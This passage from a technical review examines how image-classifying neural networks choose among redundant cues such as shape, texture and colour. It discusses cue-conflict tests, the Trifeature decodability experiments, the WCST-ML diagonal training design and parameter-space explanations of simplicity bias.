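Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the original test. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture, so when the texture comes from an image of a chair, a network that answers "chair" may be responding to parts of the chair rather than its texture. Style transfer also applies texture to the background, so texture covers a larger area than shape. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

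Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence for the second objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. Without retraining, the networks' shape bias rose about as much as training on stylised images raises it on the standard pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had seen something similar in a control experiment where they cut textures into the outlines of objects and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker, though people still preferred shape.

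Kim and colleagues checked whether the pictures convey both cues by comparing networks' accuracy on each category's stylised shapes with their accuracy on silhouettes and on edge drawings. Accuracy on the stylised shapes correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not on the silhouettes, so the stylised shapes seem to convey local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the stylised textures also correlated with accuracy on shape, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. In other pictures one cue overwhelms the other, as with a keyboard in elephant texture that is hardly recognisable as a keyboard.

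They made a new set of pictures, called REFINED-BIAS. They also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original pictures, and 66 people to name the cue in the new ones. They measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

| | Original, shape | Original, texture | REFINED-BIAS, shape | REFINED-BIAS, texture |
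|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Human agreement (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of convolutional networks, all ImageNet labels allowed | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

People's low scores for texture make 95.9% a less reliable measure of how strongly they prefer shape, since they can't prefer a cue they don't recognise. Those scores do less to explain the networks' behaviour. On the original pictures, people recognised shape much better than texture, while the networks recognised texture better than shape. If the only problem were that the pictures contained too much texture and too little shape, people should have struggled with shape too. Something about the networks must also contribute, even if it is only that they benefit more than people do from a texture repeated across the background.

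### Suppressing one feature at a time

To test reliance on each feature, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and damaged one feature at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely spares edges, and removed colour by turning the photographs grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

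| Share of normal accuracy kept | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude from the second and third columns that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture but rely mainly on local shape. In a further test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, 88% of the categories showed a larger loss from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from smoothing. The conclusion depends on the finer grid, because the basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy from the 3 × 3 shuffle than from texture smoothing.

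Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew these edges over intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. The loss of shape clearly matters, but the added edges cause a large part of the drop in accuracy.

A harder problem is that the two treatments may not be equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured that the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while a texture filter with nearly the same settings as the one in the experiment leaves 52% of the texture information. A network that relied equally on shape and texture would lose more accuracy from the shuffle because it removes more information.

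Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories:

*J* = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories).

The damage done by a treatment is then 1 − *J*(treated) / *J*(clean). If separability falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, using smooth warps to avoid the hard edges that shuffling creates. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

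This is the most direct reply to the suppression results, but it depends on the damage scale. If the fixed measurements are more sensitive to warping than a neural network is, the scale will exaggerate how much shape a warp removes, and the networks will look less reliant on shape than they are. Jiang and colleagues also disrupted shape with warps instead of shuffled pieces, which may explain some of the reversal. Kayyam defends the texture hypothesis differently. In the experiment with stripes and dots, networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the suppression test and the conflict test agreed.

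### Testing each cue in its own picture

REFINED-BIAS also uses pictures that each contain one cue, 6,000 in total, instead of pictures with conflicting cues. For 10 categories that people recognise by shape, such as the hourglass, Kim and colleagues drew the contours in white on black. For 10 categories with a distinctive surface, such as the strawberry, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them.

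They score a network by the rank *r* of the correct answer among all its labels. Sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/*r*, so a correct answer counts 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Unlike the original ratio, the two sensitivities measure how well a network recognises each cue.

ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of 0.563 to shape and 0.568 to texture, so its shape preference was almost 50%, compared with 22% on the original test. The difference between the tests was even larger for networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a picture designed to cause errors. One such ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% on the original pictures, but this did not mean it had become good at using shape, because its shape sensitivity was 0.43, lower than the ordinary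 network's.

But REFINED-BIAS never puts two cues in conflict, so a network can be equally sensitive to both and still strongly prefer one, as in the earlier example of a network that gave colour twice the weight of shape. The ResNet-50 result shows that the network can use shape about as well as texture when the pictures are clear, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

The scores also depend on the chosen categories. Kim and colleagues validated their test by checking that networks trained to use shape, for instance on stylised images, scored higher on shape preference than the baseline. The trained networks did score higher (*p* = 0.018), whereas neither the original test nor Burgert and colleagues' measure showed the expected shift. With categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture, however, the difference disappeared in Kim and colleagues' test too (*p* = 0.919). This validation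 also assumes that the training increased the networks' use of shape, which is partly what such a test is meant to measure.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers favour texture on the original pictures, even though they use attention to relate patches of a picture, which might be expected to help them use overall shape. Kim and colleagues tested six transformers trained on ImageNet. With all labels allowed, texture accounted for 66% to 79% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 81% for ResNet-50. On REFINED-BIAS, however, all six transformers were more sensitive to shape than to texture.

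It isn't clear that attention explains the transformers' results. The transformers had been trained with stronger augmentation than the convolutional networks, and in Burgert and colleagues' suppression test the ViT did about as well as a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping, but this is evidence of robustness more than of a preference for shape.

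Models trained on captioned pictures come closer to people on some of these tests. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, had the most human-like results in Burgert and colleagues' comparison. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, by training a simple ImageNet classifier on each model's features. All three significantly preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did on the original pictures. Three versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, preferred shape on both tests, so a model can prefer shape without training on captions. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and the amount and variety of data may matter more than captions.

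*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares image networks trained with and without language guidance. On conflict pictures made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the standard networks mostly followed texture, and the guided ones relied markedly more on shape. Scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the shape biases for each category, while other researchers can apply Geirhos and colleagues' ratio to all the answers together. If a network's shape bias is 10% in nine categories and 90% in the other seven, with equally many counted answers in each, the median is 10% and the ratio for all the answers together is 45%.

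The pretrained models tested by Burgert and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues date from 2023 or earlier, so the multimodal models in use in 2026 may behave differently.

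## Colour, shape and texture as redundant labels in synthetic images

A program can easily draw images in which texture and shape are equally predictive, which is not possible across ImageNet's photographs. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic images in which colour and shape, or shape and texture, always agreed. They measured how well each feature could be decoded from the networks' activations. In both pairings, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards, which suggests a way to predict from an untrained network which feature it will favour.

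### The Trifeature and Navon images

Each picture in the *Trifeature* set shows one object, such as a red striped triangle, with one of 10 shapes, one of 10 textures and one of 10 colours. A program rotates the shape by up to 45 degrees either way, places it at random on a canvas of 224 × 224 pixels and fills it with an independently rotated texture. The textures are fine enough to tell apart within a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. The set has 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, for a total of 100,000 pictures.

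To correlate two features, Hermann and Lampinen randomly paired each value of one with a value of the other, for example triangles with red and trapezoids with orange. They then set the probability that paired values would occur together. At a probability of 0.1, the features are uncorrelated, because a tenth of the triangles would be red by chance. At 0.5, half the triangles are red and the rest have other colours. At 1, every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, so the training set is confounded.

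Each training set used only 7 of the 10 values of each feature. Every validation picture contained a value of an irrelevant feature, such as a texture, that the network had not seen, so memorising whole combinations did not help. But the validation pictures kept the correlation of the training set, so a validation set for red triangles and orange trapezoids contained no orange triangles.

Hermann and Lampinen also drew 3,250 Navon figures, in which the large letter and the small ones varied independently. They used these figures only to study networks trained on one feature at a time.

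### Reading a feature from a frozen network

The networks were AlexNet and ResNet-50. After training one, Hermann and Lampinen froze its weights and trained a separate linear classifier, called a *decoder*, to name the shape, texture or colour from the activations in one of the network's upper layers. If **h** is the list of activations, the decoder computes a score for each possible value *k* of the feature,

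*s*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ,

and names the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only the decoder's own weights **w**ₖ and *b*ₖ, so the decoder succeeds only if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to identify the feature. As such a test requires, the decoder's training pictures combined the features independently.

Even with random weights, an untrained network's activations contain a lot of information about the image. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, decoders identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture, all well above the chance level of 14.3%. They identified colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. This is plausible because even a random filter responds differently to red and blue, regardless of the object's position or orientation. On the Navon figures, decoders identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy from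 AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Training a network to classify one feature made that feature more decodable, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. Training also made the irrelevant features less decodable, though they stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature *suppressed* when it is less decodable than in the untrained network.

### When two features always agree

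In the confounded sets, training made at most one of the two features more decodable, even though both predicted every label.

| Features that always agreed | More decodable after training | Where the other feature fell below its untrained level |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Shape, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer, and in ResNet-50's last layer before classification |
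| Shape and texture | Shape | Texture, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer |

The features ranked in the same order in AlexNet and ResNet-50. When colour and shape each predicted the label of every training image, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than it was from a network with random weights.

Hermann and Lampinen conclude that examining an untrained network can help predict, with little computation, which features it might use. One reason this could work is that the last step of an image classifier is itself a linear decoder. If colour can be decoded linearly before training, the network can quickly reduce its errors by adjusting the weights of that last step. Training changes weights in response to errors, so once colour gives the right labels, little error remains to make the network learn to use shape.

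Judging availability by what the trained network uses would be circular. This forecast avoids that problem because availability is measured before training and the prediction could have failed. But the evidence is thin, since the forecast was tested on only two pairings, colour with shape and shape with texture, and random guessing would have predicted both correctly one time in four. The agreement between AlexNet and ResNet-50 adds less evidence than a new pair of features would, because both networks saw the same kind of drawings. Researchers using this method must also name the candidate features in advance and supply pictures in which they vary independently.

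Hermann and Lampinen also weakened the correlation, so that one feature always gave the label and the other only sometimes agreed with it. The less reliable feature's decodability hardly changed as the correlation rose, though they had expected it to increase. In AlexNet, it rose slightly above the untrained level once the paired values occurred together in 90% of pictures. A network trained to name shapes therefore represented colour about as poorly when most triangles were red as when their colour was random.

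Another way to predict which feature a network will learn is to measure, before training, how much of the variation in the data comes from each feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) does this for handwritten digits in red or green, where the label depends on the digit and the colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour accounts for 25.43% of the variance in the raw data, and it still dominates after a transformation that approximates how a network responds early in training. The paper links this to an early preference for colour. The two cues are not equally predictive in this dataset, so the result bears more on which feature a network learns first than on which it would use if both were equally predictive.

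### A linear feature against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would use an easier feature over a more reliable one. They replaced the pictures with strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a hard feature, the *exclusive or* (XOR) of two of those digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The remaining digits in that half are noise.

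| *a* | *b* | XOR | OR | AND | OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can compute XOR. Suppose a rule answers 1 when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* > 0 and 0 otherwise. It gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) right only if *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and *w*₁ + *c* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0. It gets (0, 0) and (1, 1) right only if *c* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0, a contradiction. A network with a hidden layer can solve the problem by computing OR in one unit and AND in another, then subtracting AND from OR. For the digits (1, 1) it gets 1 − 1 = 0.

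For each example, the program chooses a label and then draws the two halves of the string separately. If the label is 1, the hard half has a 90% chance of containing a pair whose XOR is 1, such as (0, 1), and a 10% chance of a pair whose XOR is 0, such as (1, 1). The easy half works the same way, except that Hermann and Lampinen varied its predictivity from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

This training set, unlike a confounded one, contains conflict stimuli. When the hard feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the easy feature 0.8, the two disagree in 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of examples. The hard feature is right in 18% of all examples and the easy one in 8%. The best rule therefore follows the hard feature whenever they disagree and scores 90% overall, while a network that follows only the easy feature scores 80%.

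Hermann and Lampinen trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers on 256 such examples. They measured its reliance on each feature by testing it on strings in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. The network relied on XOR when the easy feature had low predictivity, and shifted towards the easy feature as that feature became more predictive. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already preferred the easy feature, although XOR predicted the label more accurately.

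Decodability before training again predicted which feature the network would come to rely on. A decoder could read the easy feature from the untrained network with about 75% accuracy, while XOR was at chance. But predictivity could outweigh this early advantage. When the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned XOR, so a prediction based only on decodability would have been wrong.

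The small training set may have contributed to the preference for the easy feature. In a related experiment, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, gave networks unlimited new examples. They used parity, which extends XOR to more digits, and the hard feature always gave the right label. An easier feature slowed the learning of the hard one, especially when the two were strongly correlated. Yet the network eventually learned the hard feature perfectly, even when the easy one agreed with it in 99% of examples. It could do so because the easy feature gave the wrong label in the remaining 1%. A fully confounded training set has no such examples, so more data of the same kind would not correct the network.

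### How alike the trained networks are

Two networks can learn the same feature but represent it differently. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks using *representational similarity analysis*. For each network, they computed how different its activations were for every pair of pictures, and measured how well these differences correlated between networks. A correlation of 1 means that pairs of pictures with more similar activations in one network also have more similar activations in the other.

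Pairs of networks trained to classify shape had an average similarity of 0.624, compared with 0.408 for pairs trained on the harder texture task. Hard features also led to less similar networks in the binary experiment. One possible reason is that a network can compute XOR in different ways. It can use an OR unit and an AND unit, or one unit for "*a* but not *b*" and another for "*b* but not *a*". The OR and AND units have the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas the other two units distinguish those inputs but have the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight-line distances between the activations for the four inputs have a correlation of −0.79 across the two solutions, even though both solutions always give the same answer.

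So low similarity between two networks doesn't show that they use different cues, and high similarity can also mislead. A network trained to output both the easy feature and XOR closely resembled one trained on a perfectly predictive easy feature, although only the first had to output XOR.

The figures for shape and texture also provide little evidence about the effect of the seed. They pool comparisons between different layers and between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and Hermann and Lampinen kept the initial weights fixed in the vision experiments. The five runs in each condition held out different feature values from training. With different initial weights, the networks might have differed more, or even learned to use another feature.

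The binary experiment also had only five runs per condition. If 20% of networks came to rely on the less commonly used feature, a sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

### Why decodability does not settle which feature a network uses

In the binary experiment, how well a feature could be decoded did not always match how much the network relied on it. Decoders read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it did not predict the label, but read XOR reliably only when the network used it. A nonlinear decoder trained on 2,048 examples did little better at recovering XOR. Qiu, Kuang and Goel likewise found that an easy feature stayed decodable after the network had fully learned the hard one.

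Failing to decode a feature can be stronger evidence about whether a network uses it than succeeding. A network's last step is a linear classifier, so if no linear decoder can recover a feature from the layer just before it, that feature can hardly determine the answer. This argument applies only to that layer, and only when decoding fails almost completely. In the colour-and-shape networks, shape was harder to decode than colour but could still be decoded to some extent.

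For the drawings, Hermann and Lampinen reported only how decodable each feature was. They did not report whether a network trained on red triangles and orange trapezoids would label an orange triangle by its colour or its shape, so their result does not establish a cue preference. This matters most for shape and texture. Shape was more decodable than texture, but this may not contradict the texture bias of ImageNet networks. AlexNet trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture on conflict pictures, even though shape was more decodable than texture in its last convolutional layer.

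How strongly a network represents a feature is not a reliable measure of how much it uses that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, until they answered both perfectly on new inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, although the network needed both equally for its task. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so the order of learning accounts for part of it.

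In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues also tested directly which feature a classifier would use. They trained new classifiers on the activations of such networks, with labels that both features predicted equally well, and then tested them on examples in which the features disagreed. When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. This supports the link between how strongly a network represents a feature and whether that feature is used, although the network had already learned both features before the new classifiers were trained.

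The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that the results were predictable from the difficulty of the features. Colour can be read from individual pixels, shape requires some tolerance to rotation and position, and texture requires statistics over an area. Another reviewer disagreed because ease of learning was one of the factors the paper was meant to study.

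The objection is fair for the drawings, because Hermann and Lampinen did not test whether the networks would still prefer colour if it were harder to decode or shape were easier. The networks may have preferred colour for some reason other than its decodability. A third reviewer suggested testing two features of equal difficulty. That would also be a better test of the seed, which can affect the outcome more when neither feature is easier to learn. The NeurIPS meta-review listed the uncontrolled difficulty and the uncertain relevance to realistic images as unresolved concerns.

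### Later uses of Trifeature

Recent papers mostly use Trifeature to test models that combine two inputs. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) introduced a version with paired images, and *InfMasking* (2025) used 10,000 such pairs for training. *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) used the benchmark to measure how well a model captures information available only from both images together. None of these experiments repeats the test of which redundant label a model learns to use.

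Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closest to a replication with many seeds. They drew similar objects in 10 colours, textures and shapes, varied the three features independently, and trained 32 networks of each design to identify all three. Both plain convolutional networks and ResNets learned colour first and shape last. Plain networks also represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each picture and reduced each feature to two classes, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

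These results weaken the general claim that networks favour shape over texture. In the new drawings, shape was the slowest feature to learn, whereas in Trifeature, texture was the hardest to decode before training. The new shapes and textures were simpler than Trifeature's and did not rotate, so the order of difficulty probably depends on how the features are drawn. The ResNet results also show that the feature a network learns first is not always the one it represents most strongly at the end.

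Other researchers have trained networks on Trifeature by *contrastive learning*, which uses no labels. The network receives two altered copies of a picture and has to match them while telling them apart from other pictures. Colour, shape and texture can all help with this. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (*Learning the Unlearned*, 2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with two such methods, then measured how accurately a linear decoder could predict each feature.

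| Method | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100% | 92% | 44% |
| MoCo-v2 | 100% | 99% | 85% |

Colour ranks first here too, but texture now ranks above shape. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, also found texture more decodable than shape in every setting they tested. One likely reason is that SimCLR normally trains on random crops, which favour texture, whereas Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images.

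Even colour's lead depended on the training method. Contrastive learning has a setting called the *temperature*, τ, which controls how much weight training gives to pictures that are easy to confuse. A non-matching picture with similarity *s* to the original counts in proportion to exp(*s*/τ). If a picture of the same colour has a similarity of 0.8 and one of a different colour has a similarity of 0.2, the first counts about 3 times as much as the second at a temperature of 0.5, and about 400 times as much at 0.1. Colour cannot separate two pictures of the same colour, so a low temperature pushes the network towards using shape and texture.

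Robinson and colleagues found that, in their trained networks, colour was easy to decode at high temperatures but shape and texture were not. At low temperatures, shape and texture became much more decodable and colour less so. Colour was highly decodable from the untrained network in both cases, so a forecast based only on the untrained network would have missed the change.

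## Four equally valid cues and the complexity of each

Hermann and Lampinen measured how strongly their networks represented two redundant features, but not which one the networks used to choose a label. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which up to four cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels. Networks of three different designs relied most on the same cue. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the cues. They argue that far more weight settings implement a simple rule, such as one about colour, than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at the simple rule.

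### The diagonal training set

The design is called WCST-ML, after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test of how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. Suppose every picture has one of three colours and one of three shapes, with the colours and the shapes each numbered 1 to 3. The *diagonal training set* contains only the pictures whose colour and shape have the same number, and that number is the label. These pictures lie on the diagonal of the grid below. The grid shows the answers of a network that has learned to classify by colour.

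| | Circle (1) | Square (2) | Triangle (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red (1)** | 1 (also matches shape) | 1 | 1 |
| **Green (2)** | 2 | 2 (also matches shape) | 2 |
| **Blue (3)** | 3 | 3 | 3 (also matches shape) |

The *unbiased accuracy* for a cue is the share of correct answers across the whole grid when that cue alone determines the correct answer. For *K* cues with *L* classes each, it is

accₖ = (1/*L*ᴷ) Σ Pr[*f*(*X*) = *i*ₖ],

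where *f*(*X*) is the network's answer to a picture *X*, *i*ₖ is the number that cue *k* has in that picture, and the sum runs over all *L*ᴷ combinations. The network in the grid has an unbiased accuracy of 100% for colour. For shape, its answer is correct only in the three diagonal cells out of nine, or one third. The same holds for any number of cues: a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/*L* on each of the others, because a given colour shares its number with only one shape in *L*.

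Unlike cue preference, unbiased accuracy includes the diagonal pictures, on which all the cues agree. In this example, a score of 33% for shape means that the network ignores shape, not that it follows shape a third of the time.

### What the networks preferred

Scimeca and colleagues used images from DSprites, a collection of 737,280 pictures of simple shapes on a black background. The shapes vary in scale, orientation and position, and the researchers added colour. They used three classes each of colour, scale, shape and orientation, and let position vary at random. They trained a feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a small convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each from 10 random initialisations.

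All three networks preferred colour by a wide margin. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored close to 100% for colour and about 33% for each of the other cues, so they made almost no use of those cues. ResNet20 made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

Scores of 33% cannot be used to rank the remaining cues, so the researchers also trained networks with colour no longer a predictive cue. All three designs then relied most on scale, followed by shape and orientation.

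The results varied little between initialisations in most cases. Ten runs can still miss a minority of seeds that lead to a different preference, but this consistency contrasts clearly with the maze agents that divided roughly evenly between red and green. Two colours are probably much closer in complexity than colour and orientation, which would give the seed more influence over which cue is preferred.

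Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment with UTKFace, a set of 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They used two classes per cue, so a network that ignored a cue would score 50% when tested on it. Networks of all three designs favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, though no cue dominated as colour had. When ethnicity no longer predicted the label, the networks favoured gender. A network meant to judge age could therefore learn to judge ethnicity instead if the two were correlated in its training data. The researchers attribute the preference for ethnicity to skin colour, but they didn't vary skin colour separately from other facial features.

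None of the three labelled cues alone fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal faces. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. This is plausible for photographs, which may differ in lighting or hairstyle, but a mixture of the labelled cues could produce a similar result. A network that takes a majority vote among ethnicity, gender and age classifies every diagonal face correctly, yet its unbiased accuracy for each cue is only 75%. Single-cue tests would help distinguish these explanations.

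### The ranking in other drawings

Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *DiagViB-6* with six features: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. They used handwritten digits as the shapes and made two features at a time agree perfectly in training. Each feature had three classes, and they averaged the results over five random choices of classes.

When hue and scale agreed in training, a ResNet18 matched the scale in only 1% of conflict pictures. When hue and shape agreed, it matched the shape in 0%. The network therefore relied on hue over both scale and shape, as with colour in DSprites. It also relied on position over every other feature, and never relied on texture over another feature. Texture was hard to learn in these drawings even without a competing cue. The network identified it in 62% of pictures, compared with at least 99% for each of the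 other features.

A ResNet50 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs relied less on position and relied more on hue than on position, so the ranking can depend on earlier training as well as on the cues. Eulig and colleagues also caution that their choice of classes was arbitrary and that the ranking applies to their dataset. The same caution applies to DSprites.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) later used the diagonal design to train and evaluate groups of networks that are meant to rely on different cues.

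### Three tests of how common each solution is

Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in *parameter space*. Many points give a perfect score on the diagonal set. Some of these networks follow colour and others follow orientation, but no network can follow both perfectly. If the networks that follow colour occupy a much larger region, training may be more likely to end there.

Training on the diagonal set rarely produces a network that follows orientation, so Scimeca and colleagues obtained one by training a ResNet20 on all combinations of the cues, labelled by orientation. They did the same for each of the other cues, then compared the resulting solutions in three ways.

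**Flatness.** The researchers moved the weights away from each solution in random directions and measured how fast the loss, or training error, rose on the diagonal set. It rose slowly around the colour solution and steeply around the orientation solution. They also estimated the average curvature,

κ ≈ (mean of *L*(θ + ε*r*) − *L*(θ)) / ε²,

where *L* is the loss, θ the solution, *r* a random direction and ε the distance moved. If the loss rises by 0.04 on average at a distance of 2, the curvature is 0.01.

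**Retraining after a perturbation.** They shifted a trained network's weights by a random amount, retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 passes through the data, and checked which cue it followed. A cue's *basin of attraction* is the region of weights from which training returns to that cue. Colour networks returned to colour even after large shifts, while networks that had followed another cue increasingly followed colour as the shifts grew. The face networks did not settle on a clear cue within 50 passes.

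**Zero-loss paths.** The researchers connected two solutions, θ₁ and θ₂, by a curve,

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²θ₁ + 2*t*(1 − *t*)θₘ + *t*²θ₂,

and adjusted the middle point θₘ until the loss on the diagonal set stayed near zero all the way along. Somewhere on the curve the network must switch from one cue to the other. On the path from colour to orientation, the networks followed colour until close to the orientation end.

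| Measure | DSprites | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, strongest first | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Flatness | Colour flat, orientation steep | Gender steepest |
| Basin of attraction, largest first | Colour, shape, scale, orientation | Ethnicity, gender, age |
| Longer part of the path | Colour, against orientation | Ethnicity, against gender |
| Fewest parameters needed | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Not measured |

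The measures agree about colour and orientation, but shape ranks above scale in the basin measure. Gender has the steepest surface, although it is the second most preferred face cue. The tests therefore support a difference between the extremes better than a full ranking.

None of them measures the volume of a region directly. Random directions can be especially misleading in many dimensions. Suppose one region extends 1 unit from its centre in half of its main directions and 100 units in the other half. Its edge is about 1.4 units away along a typical random direction. A second region that extends 1.5 units in every direction would look slightly larger, but even with only 100 weights, the first region has about 10⁸² times the volume of the second.

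*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that this problem is severe in real networks, where estimates from random directions are usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Using a better method, Scherlis and Belrose found that a network trained to generalise badly occupied a smaller volume than an ordinary one. This fits the idea that training favours large regions, but they did not compare networks that follow different cues.

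The path test has a similar weakness, because it locates the switch along only one curve. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found curved low-loss paths between networks that relied on different cues, but no straight ones. They note that the curve depends on the data used to find it, so the switch might occur at a different point on another curve between the same two networks.

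A basin can also be defined more strictly. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) relates its size to the probability that training from random initial weights ends at a given function. Under this definition, the size of the colour basin is how often training produces a colour network, which the 10 initialisations already estimate, so it restates the preference for colour rather than explaining it. Scimeca and colleagues' perturbation test avoids this circularity, but it explores the area around trained solutions rather than the points where training normally starts.

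### The smallest network that can learn a cue

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Scimeca and colleagues define the complexity of a cue as that of the simplest function *f* that reproduces the cue's labels on the training pictures:

*K*(cue) = min *K*(*f*), over all *f* with *L*(*f*) < δ,

where δ is a small permitted error. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used the number of parameters in a network as a substitute. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on one cue at a time and looked for the smallest that made fewer than 1% errors on its training set.

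Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The networks' preferences followed the same order, a match that would occur by chance one time in 24.

Like decodability before training, this measure of a cue's availability does not depend on which cue a network prefers when the cues compete, since each small network learned a single cue. However, Scimeca and colleagues used it to explain preferences they had observed, not to predict new ones, and they made no estimates for faces. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* puts a similar idea to practical use by training a low-capacity network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut.

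### The simplicity-bias bound

To connect complexity with the number of solutions, Scimeca and colleagues rely on a result about random weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the probability of obtaining a function *f* from random weights satisfies

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K̃(*f*) + *b*),

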